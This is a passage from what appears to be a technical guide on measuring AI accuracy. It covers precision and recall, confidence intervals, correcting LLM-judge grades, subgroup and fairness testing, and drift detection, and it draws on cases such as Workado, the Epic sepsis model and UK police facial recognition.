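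| | Assessors: total loss | Assessors: anything else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: total loss | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Classifier: anything else | 10 | 950 | 960 |
| All | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Four common metrics come straight from these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all photos with the right label: (20 + 950) ÷ 1,000 = 97%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of total-loss labels that are right: 20 ÷ 40 = 50%.
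- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real total losses that the classifier finds: 20 ÷ 30 = 67%.
- The false positive rate is the share of other photos that the classifier wrongly labels as total losses: 20 ÷ 970 = 2.1%. Specificity is the remaining 97.9%.

A classifier that never reported a total loss would also score 97%, because it would be right about 970 of the 1,000 photos. Plain accuracy doesn't distinguish the two because total losses are rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so uncommon in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

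Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how common the outcome is. If 300 of the 1,000 photos showed total losses, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would rise from 50% to 93%. A developer who tests on photos with a larger share of total losses than the insurer receives will therefore report a higher precision than the insurer will get in practice.

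The choice between these metrics depends on which errors matter more. A missed total loss may delay a payment, while a false one may lead the insurer to write off a repairable car. A combined score such as F1, an average of precision and recall weighted toward the lower of the two, is 57% here and does not show which error is more common. Declaring precision and recall separately is clearer.

A classifier's confidence scores are well calibrated if, among photos it labels with about 90% confidence, about 90% of the labels are right. If only 80% are right, the classifier is overconfident. Overconfidence would matter to the insurer even if overall accuracy were satisfactory, because the system uses the confidence score to decide which photos a person sees.

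### Drawing the sample and finding the right answers

The insurer should draw its test cases at random from the log of incoming claims, because a log of completed claims would leave out photos that failed to upload or made the system time out. The insurer should also draw whole claims instead of single photos, because photos of one car in the same bad light tend to succeed or fail together. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise the same problem with skin images, several of which may come from one patient.

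A random sample contains few rare cases, so the insurer can sample more of them and correct for this afterwards. Suppose, with one photo per claim for simplicity, that the classifier labels 400 of a month's 10,000 photos as total losses. The insurer checks 200 of those and finds 100 labels right (50%), then checks 400 of the other 9,600 and finds 376 right (94%). Pooling the results would give 476 ÷ 600, or 79%. Weighting each group by its share of the month's photos gives 0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 94% = 92.2%, which is the figure to compare with the declaration. The same method can supply enough cases to report accuracy by group, though those results also need adjusting for the number of comparisons.

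The ground truth in this test is human judgement, so the insurer has to test that judgement too. Two assessors should label each photo without seeing the classifier's answer or each other's, and a third should settle disagreements. If the first two agree on only 95% of photos, a difference between 94% and 96% accuracy means little. Privacy rules may also limit which live cases people can look at. *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 13 machine-learning practitioners, lists this among the obstacles to checking correctness in production.

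#### Labels that arrive late or never

The correct answers for some claims take months to arrive. If the final finding comes from the repair shop, simple claims close first, and a test that counts only closed claims will make the classifier look better than it is. The insurer should pick claims by filing date, wait until most have closed, and report how many remain open. Suppose 960 of 1,000 sampled claims have closed, and the classifier was right on 900 of them. Accuracy on closed claims is 93.8%. Accuracy on all 1,000 must lie between 90% (if the classifier is wrong on every open claim) and 94% (if it is right on every one). Drift testing includes methods for estimating accuracy before labels arrive.

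Other labels are available only when the system makes a particular decision. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so it never finds out how many of the applicants its system rejected would have repaid. In the claims system, assessors normally see only the hardest photos, those that score below 0.85, so the insurer can't use their findings to measure accuracy on the photos that went through unchecked. The insurer can fix this by sending a random share of all photos, perhaps 2%, to an assessor.

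Accuracy is harder to test when a prediction changes the outcome. If a model correctly warns of an infection and treatment then prevents it, the records show a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows as the model becomes more successful. Hospitals could measure accuracy fairly by withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients, but those patients might then miss a useful warning. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a model can harm patients while its score stays high, and a lower score after release may mean that treatment has improved. In such settings, anyone relying on an accuracy figure from live use also needs to check what happened to the patients.

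### The confidence interval

Even a perfectly random sample gives a slightly different result each time. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: over many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The simplest formula works badly when accuracy is near 100% or the sample is small. For 49 correct answers out of 50, it gives 94.1% to 101.9%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a measured accuracy p in a sample of n cases, with z = 1.96,

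centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For 49 out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 89.5% to 99.6%.

Now suppose the insurer tests its declared 94% on 1,000 photos and finds 921 labels correct. The interval is centred on 91.9% with a half-width of 1.7 points, so it runs from about 90.3% to 93.6%. The declared figure lies above the interval, so the test contradicts the claim.

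With 184 correct out of 200, the measured accuracy is almost the same, 92.0%, but the interval is about 87.4% to 95.0%. This includes 94%, so the smaller test does not contradict the claim. It does not confirm the claim either, because a true accuracy of 88% would also fit. This gives a provider who wants to keep a doubtful figure a reason to test on few cases, so the test plan should fix the sample size in advance. Measuring an accuracy near 94% to within one percentage point either way takes about 2,200 photos. If the test finds no errors, the insurer needs a different kind of bound, which is part of setting acceptance criteria.

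The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for wrong labels, a biased sample or later changes to the system. It also assumes that the cases are independent, which is easy to forget with language models because a tester can run the same case many times. If the insurer runs its assistant five times on each of 200 claim files, it gets 1,000 answers. But if the assistant always succeeds on some files and always fails on the others, those answers contain no more information about claims in general than 200 would.

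In February 2026, the US standards agency published a report on this subject, NIST AI 800-3. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces it, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the expected score on the wider range of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider uncertainty intervals because it accounts for chance in the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider range. The insurer needs generalized accuracy for its declared figure because next month's claims will not be the ones in its test set.

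NIST calculated intervals for 22 language models on three benchmarks. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Repeating each question improved precision. A statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty improved it further but required more assumptions. A companion NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until 31 March 2026.

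### Grading generated text

The assistant's chat answers have no single correct wording, so a program cannot simply compare them with a stored answer. People can grade them against written criteria, for example that the answer includes the right excess and no promise of anything the policy excludes. As with photos, two people should independently grade some of the answers.

Human grading is slow, so many testers use a second language model as a judge. The judge accepts some bad answers and rejects some good ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how these mistakes bias the average score. A judge that accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. It also makes a real gain of ten percentage points appear as six. Grading more answers with the same judge does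 not reduce the bias.

Having people grade a small sample too can correct the bias. Suppose the judge grades 5,000 random conversations and approves 84%. People and the judge then both grade another 300. People approve 240 (80%). The judge approves 255 (85%), made up of 228 of the 240 that people approved and 27 of the 60 that they rejected.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human result and adjusts it by what the judge found in the large sample:

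corrected accuracy = human score on the small sample + λ × (judge's score on the large sample − judge's score on the small sample)

With λ = 1, this is 80% + (84% − 85%) = 79%. In a refined version, PPI++, the tester chooses λ to make the uncertainty as small as possible, which means relying less on a poor judge. Lee and colleagues prefer an older correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which uses the judge's sensitivity (here 228 ÷ 240 = 95%) and specificity (33 ÷ 60 = 55%):

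corrected accuracy = (judge's score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.84 + 0.55 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.55 − 1) = 78%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 84% | ±1.0, ignoring the judge's errors |
| People alone | 80% | ±4.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 78% | ±7.3 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 79% | ±4.2 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.59 | 79.4% | ±3.8 |

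The judge's own margin is by far the narrowest, and none of the corrected estimates fall within it. The correction saves little human work in this example. People alone would have to grade about 425 conversations to reach ±3.8 points, so the judge replaces about 125 human grades, and a better judge would replace more.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator looks poor here, but Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the small sample has a different mix of good and bad answers from the large one. Prediction-powered inference can go wrong in that case. The result for Rogan–Gladen holds only if the judge's error rates depend solely on whether an answer is good.

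Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how that condition can fail. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Guessing gives a J of 0, and a perfect judge has a J of 1. On biology exam questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 when grading answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. Using one set of human grades to correct both models' biology scores ranked the worse model above the better one, with an interval that made the wrong ranking look certain. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model under comparison and the difference between them. If the insurer replaces the model behind its assistant, it should therefore have people grade a fresh sample before comparing the old scores with the new ones.

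### Workado's 98% claim

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced a complaint against the company and a proposed settlement. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published its results on academic and non-academic text.

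Workado took its figure from test results on academic text, but it sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The second figure is recall, but the FTC called it accuracy in its press release and compared the tool to a coin toss. That comparison understates the model's performance. If the test set was half human and half AI text, and both figures come from the same test, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human texts, while a coin toss would have recognised about half. The advertised claim was still wrong by more than 20 points.

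The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) says this evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". The company must also keep the evidence and describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. The order runs for 20 years. The FTC relied on the general ban on deceptive practices, so it needed no special law on AI.

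### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, supplied a model that scored each patient every 15 minutes for risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC (here, the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without) of 76% to 83%. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and found an AUC of 63%.

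The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It found the other 843, which gives a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Its overall accuracy works out at about 80%, whereas a model that never raised an alert would have scored 93%.

Most of the dispute was about ground truth. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not consider Epic's analysis wrong, but said its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The university's *Epic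 sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of several hospitals, which found the model did worse where sepsis and complex illness were more common.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. False alarms were still common. When the alert level was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. The score needed to catch that share varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's alert level could get very different results.

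The study counted sepsis only where clinicians had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so its figures leave out untreated cases. It also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the model's original version.

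Measured accuracy also depends on whether predictions are assessed per stay or per hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area both ways, using the second version without local tuning. With one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. With hourly predictions, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-stay method makes the model look better because, for patients with sepsis, it considers only the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alerts. The hourly analysis also depends on choices, such as how far ahead a prediction should count, but it is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

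## Accuracy for particular groups and conditions

A system can be accurate on average and still fail a small group badly, because a small group has little effect on the average. Suppose 2% of the insurer's claims include letters in Polish, and the assistant reads 60% of those claims correctly and 95% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%, so the failure lowers the average by only 0.7 percentage points. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examined a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers on 88% of items overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories.

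### Choosing groups and conditions

Testers should choose groups based on who is meant to use the system, what inputs they will give it, and whom its errors could harm.

| Group or condition | Why the claims system's accuracy might differ | How the insurer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The rented model may have learned less from some languages | Automatic language detection |
| Device and upload route | Some phones and apps compress photos heavily | Upload log |
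| Lighting | Dents are harder to see at night | Brightness of the photo |
| Document type | Handwritten estimates are harder to read than printed ones | Assessors mark a sample |
| Site | Repair shops in different regions describe damage differently | Shop's address |
| Claimant's age | Older and younger claimants may describe accidents differently | Date of birth on the policy |
| Claimant's ethnicity | Names or ways of writing may influence the proposed payment | The insurer does not record it |

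A system may be accurate on handwritten documents and on Polish ones but not on handwritten Polish ones, so combinations matter too. However, five languages, three document types, two upload routes and two lighting conditions make 60 combinations, most of which will contain few claims. The insurer should choose a short list of main comparisons before the test and treat any other pattern it notices as something to check on new data. These comparisons use claims as they arrive, whereas deliberately darkening or damaging the photos is a robustness test.

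### Which error rates to compare

Accuracy combines different kinds of error, so two groups can have equal accuracy and very different false positive rates. Suppose the classifier sees 1,000 photos of older cars and 1,000 of newer cars, with 100 total losses in each set, and makes 40 mistakes in each. Its accuracy is 96% for both. Among older cars, it misses 5 total losses and wrongly labels 35 repairable cars as total losses, a false positive rate of 35 ÷ 900, or 3.9%. Among newer cars, it misses 35 total losses and wrongly labels 5 repairable cars, a rate of 0.6%. A repairable older car is therefore seven times as likely to be written off by mistake as a repairable newer one.

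Often, not every rate can be made equal across groups. Suppose recall and precision are both 80% for older and newer cars, but total losses make up 10% of the older cars and 2% of the newer ones. Per 1,000 older cars, the classifier finds 80 total losses and wrongly reports 20, a false positive rate of 2.2%. Per 1,000 newer cars, it finds 16 and wrongly reports 4, a false positive rate of 0.4%. As long as total losses are more common among older cars, the false positive rates will differ if recall and precision are equal. The insurer has to decide which error does the most harm, and to whom, and first compare the rate of that error between groups.

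### Police facial recognition in the UK

British police use facial recognition in several ways, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, has tested the main algorithms for differences between groups. Mansfield (2023) reported the first results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. In summer 2022, volunteers walked through crowds in London and Cardiff at five police deployments of live facial recognition, which compares faces in a video feed with a watchlist. Mansfield later replayed the video through the same software, NEC's NeoFace, with the volunteers on the watchlist.

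At the software's default match threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers, with no statistically significant difference by sex or ethnicity. It recognised 83% of those under 20 and 90% of older volunteers. But all the under-18s had come on the busiest day, when taller people often hid shorter ones from the camera, so the test could not fully separate the effect of age from those of height and crowding. False positives were rare at 0.6 but became more common at 0.58 and 0.56, where they affected significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or White ones. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above.

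The results published in December 2025 concern retrospective recognition, in which police compare a still image, such as one from a security camera, with photos of people they have arrested. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested version 5.5 of the Cognitec algorithm used to search the Police National Database. The test used photos of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. The person was in the reference set in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

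A threshold removes candidates whose similarity score is too low. Without one, the correct person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows recall (the share of the 3,513 searches that returned the right person) and the false positive rate (the share of the 3,914 searches that returned anyone).

| Threshold | Recall, everyone | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
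|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, recall was nearly equal, at 99.4% for Asian, 99.2% for Black and 98.7% for White volunteers. The false positive rates differed much more, at 4.0% for Asian, 5.5% for Black and 0.04% for White volunteers. Reporting these rates by sex alone would have given 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, hiding the much larger gap between Black women and Black men.

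Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive but created a different disparity. Recall fell to 98% for Asian, 91% for White and 87% for Black volunteers, and to 83% for Black men. The threshold therefore determines both the number of errors and which groups they affect.

In a retrospective search, a false match can harm the person in the custody photo, who may become a suspect. The laboratory estimated the race and sex of the people wrongly matched if searches followed the pattern of police arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests it used but would make up 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.7. White men accounted for 69% of arrests and would make up 29% of the wrong candidates. Black women's share rose to 37% when each group had the same number of searches. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more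 than bias in the algorithm does.

#### The threshold the police used

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that, at the setting police used, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. It also states that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It does not give the threshold. In the laboratory's results, recall reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 or below, where the differences between groups were large, so the police probably used a threshold in that range.

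Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, and the share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the change a month later, after forces complained that they were losing leads. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the council both announced and reversed the increase in November 2024. Some of the lost matches would have been false, but the percentages do not show how many.

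Wilding and Boffey also write that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. The rates were 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women, and the 0.1% probably came from a single search. The gap of nearly ten percentage points is well established, but the ratio could easily have been 30 or 300.

The laboratory's figures would not apply directly to police work even if a threshold were published. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photos, roughly a hundred times as many as the test set, and a larger database gives more chances of a false match. Images from doorbells and security cameras are also often lower in quality than the volunteers' photos.

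#### The response, and the next algorithm

In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. The Home Office pointed to an existing safeguard, in which a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. Police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

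In its November 2026 report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS acknowledges steps against algorithmic bias but warns that more is needed to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests. Investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. Biometric Update reports that inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. The laboratory had tested only the algorithm, so its results do not show how many false matches human reviewers catch.

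The Home Office had also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's own scale. Outside that range, results differed between groups. At 7727, recall was 97.4% for Asian, 95.2% for White and 92.5% for Black volunteers. The Home Office plans to base its settings on this test and other evidence, and to monitor the results in use. The police were still waiting for the new system in November 2026.

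Essex Police uses live facial recognition software from Corsight but took a threshold from a test of NEC's software. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the force promised equal false positive rates at that threshold, "0.6 or above", although scores from different algorithms are not comparable. The laboratory later tested Corsight's software at the force's actual setting of 55 and found a recall of 89%. Cambridge researchers measured 50.7% at the same setting in a field trial with actors. Cameras, crowds or software versions may explain the difference, and any of them could also affect some groups more than others.

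### How many cases each group needs

To compare two groups, the tester has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, the acceptable rate of false alarms and the power (the chance of detecting a real difference of that size). If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a two-sided test, zα is 1.96 at a 5% false-alarm rate and zβ is 0.84 at 80% power. Distinguishing 90% accuracy from 85% therefore requires 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 683 cases per group.

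If Polish letters appear in 2% of claims, a simple random sample would need about 34,000 claims to include 683 with Polish letters. Targeted sampling requires far fewer checks. The insurer can check every claim with Polish letters for three and a half months, at about 200 a month, along with 683 random claims from everyone else. If time matters more than labelling costs, it can check 4,000 of the other claims and only about 430 with Polish letters, which takes just over two months.

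The formula applies to independent cases, but the laboratory's 3,914 searches used photos of only 401 people. The laboratory's standard error for Black women at threshold 0.8 was 2.6 points, about twice what the same number of independent searches would have given. Adding photos of other women would have reduced this error more than adding photos of the same 60.

A test that is too small will often find no significant difference between groups even when one exists. With 200 claims per group, the insurer would miss a true difference between 90% and 85% about two times in three. One of the laboratory's criteria has this weakness, because it counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences for Corsight's software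 at threshold 55, yet recall ranged from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men. Testers learn more by reporting a confidence interval for the gap and comparing it with the largest gap the provider would accept.

### Testing many groups at once

If the insurer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a system that treats every group equally, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Three common corrections reduce this risk:

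- **Bonferroni** divides the level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result counts only if its p-value is at most 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the groups overlap.
- **Holm** gives the same guarantee but detects more. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.
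- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k ÷ 20, and reports the first k differences. Its standard guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence.

Suppose the five smallest p-values from 20 tests are 0.001, 0.0026, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the others are above 0.05. One difference is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for problems that the insurer will check on new data, while Bonferroni and Holm suit a final claim about particular groups. Stricter significance levels need larger samples. At the Bonferroni level, detecting a difference between 90% and 85% accuracy takes about 1,300 cases per group.

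The laboratory's Cognitec report mentions the problem of multiple comparisons but says corrections are unnecessary. After applying Holm's method to its 12 main comparisons, the differences by ethnicity, by age, and between Black women and Black men remain statistically significant, but the overall difference in false positives between women and men (p = 0.025) does not.

### Adaptive auditing

A fixed list of groups can miss a failure nobody expected. Many testers therefore work adaptively, trying a few cases, seeing where the system struggles, and testing more there. Standard statistical tests are not designed for this. If a tester keeps checking the p-value as results come in and can continue indefinitely, the test will eventually signal a problem even if the system has none.

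Zhou and colleagues designed a method for such audits that tests two opposed hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that every group above a minimum size, such as 5% of cases, meets a target accuracy. The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's search strategy will find a group below the target within a set number of cases. Strong evidence against the model's hypothesis means the system has a failing group, while strong evidence against the auditor's means only that the system passed this audit.

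The evidence is an e-process, which works like a gambler's wealth. The auditor starts with €1 and, before each case, chooses a group and bets that the system will do badly on a random case from it. Suppose the target accuracy is 90% and the auditor bets as if the true accuracy were 70%. A wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.70 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.78. If the group's true accuracy is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. If accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average.

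After four wrong answers in nine cases, the wealth reaches 3⁴ × 0.78⁵, or about €23. The auditor may declare a failure once it reaches €20, which is 1 ÷ 0.05. In a fair or losing game, the chance of ever turning €1 into €20 is at most 5%, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at €20 would make a profit on average. This limit covers the whole sequence of bets, so the auditor can check the wealth after every case, change groups and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. The auditor needs a separate sample to measure any group's accuracy, because the final wealth does not measure it.

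Zhou and colleagues tried the method on science questions with simulated failures, mostly in chemistry. The method sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. An auditor who knew from the start where the failures were needed about 15 to 25 observations, while auditors who had to learn where they were generally needed more. On the clinical notes, an automated auditor learned to focus on the categories with low accuracy.

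Passing a weak audit is little evidence that a system works for every group. In the simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a failing group, because they rarely sampled that group. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows the system is sound for every sufficiently large group only if the auditor would eventually find any failure, and only as the budget grows without limit. They also prove that no valid test of this kind can usefully declare a pass before the budget runs out. If the minimum group size is 5%, even a perfect audit could miss a failure on the insurer's Polish letters, which appear in only 2% of claims.

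### Missing group data

The insurer knows its customers' ages but not their ethnicity, so it cannot compare error rates by ethnicity from its own records. It could ask customers to volunteer their ethnicity, but those who answer may differ from those who do not, so it should report results for the second group separately as "unknown". It could also pay consenting people to submit invented claims, much as the NPL recruited actors and police cadets. This would avoid the gaps in customer records, but the test may differ from real use.

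A cheaper option is to use a proxy, such as guessing ethnicity from a name or postcode. Errors in the proxy usually make the accuracy gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a group makes up 2% of customers, and the system's accuracy is 85% for them and 95% for everyone else. If the proxy identifies 80% of the group but also wrongly includes 5% of other customers, only about a quarter of the people it selects belong to the group. The ten-point gap then appears as about 2.4 points. If the proxy's mistakes are related to the system's mistakes, the measured gap can be too large or too small. The insurer should check the proxy against volunteers' own answers before relying on it.

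EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes ethnicity, health and religion but not age or sex. Sensitive information that a company infers from other data can fall under the same restrictions, so using a proxy does not avoid them. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI extended this exception to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, which could help the insurer. The use must still be strictly necessary, so a company has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It also has to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

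## Detecting drift in data and performance

The claims that reach the insurer may change even if the system stays the same. Measuring accuracy again would reveal any drop, but the labels this requires can arrive months late. Drift detection looks for earlier signs in the photos, the letters and the system's own outputs, which are available immediately.

### Three kinds of drift

In the usual notation, x is an input, such as a photo, and y is its correct answer, such as a damage class. P(x) describes how common each kind of input is, P(y) how common each answer is, and P(y|x) how likely each answer is for a given input.

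- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. In winter, more claimants photograph their cars in the dark, but each photo still has the same correct class.
- In label shift, P(y) changes, while the inputs that belong to each answer look the same as before. Icy roads cause worse crashes, so total losses rise from 3% to 12% of claims, but a wrecked car looks no different.
- In concept drift, P(y|x) changes. The insurer writes off a car if repairing it would cost too much for its value. If repair prices rise, a photo that showed serious damage last year may show a total loss this year.

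The insurer can detect covariate shift without labels, for example by measuring the brightness of the photos. It can partly detect label shift because the classifier reports more total losses, but an increase in false reports of total losses would look the same. It can't detect concept drift from the photos if they look the same as before.

A visible shift in the data may do no harm. If many claimants buy phones with better cameras, their photos change and accuracy probably improves. A loss of accuracy without a visible shift is more dangerous. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) added artificial drift to a fraud-research dataset of about 590,000 transactions. Monitoring without labels detected covariate shift every time, but never detected concept drift that left the inputs unchanged.

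### Drift statistics

The population stability index compares how data fall into groups in two periods. If pᵢ is the old share of group i and qᵢ is the new share, then

index = sum over all groups of (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Suppose the insurer divides last year's repair estimates into four groups of equal size, and this month's estimates are mostly cheaper.

| Repair estimate | Last year | This month | Contribution |
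|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln 1.6 = 0.071 |
| Fairly low | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln 1.2 = 0.009 |
| Fairly high | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.8 = 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln 0.4 = 0.137 |

The index is about 0.23. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual cut-offs, a rule of thumb from credit scoring. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. Solozobov notes that many financial firms use a single cut-off of 0.2, so the insurer's 0.23 would raise an alarm under that cut-off but count as a small change under the rule of thumb.

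Neither convention accounts for sample size. If nothing has changed, the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the two sample sizes. With four groups and 100 estimates from each period, chance alone pushes the index above 0.1 about 17% of the time. With 10,000 from each period, anything above 0.0016 is statistically significant at the 5% level. A change from 25% in each group to 26%, 26%, 24% and 24% exceeds that threshold but would hardly matter in practice. The insurer should therefore decide beforehand how large a shift would matter, and use the significance test only to rule out chance.

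The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares old and new data without sorting values into groups. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each dataset at or below that value, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. If 20% of the classifier's confidence scores used to fall below 0.85 and 29% do now, the largest gap is at least nine percentage points. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the gap must be about 13.6 points with 200 photos from each period, but only 1.9 points with 10,000 from each.

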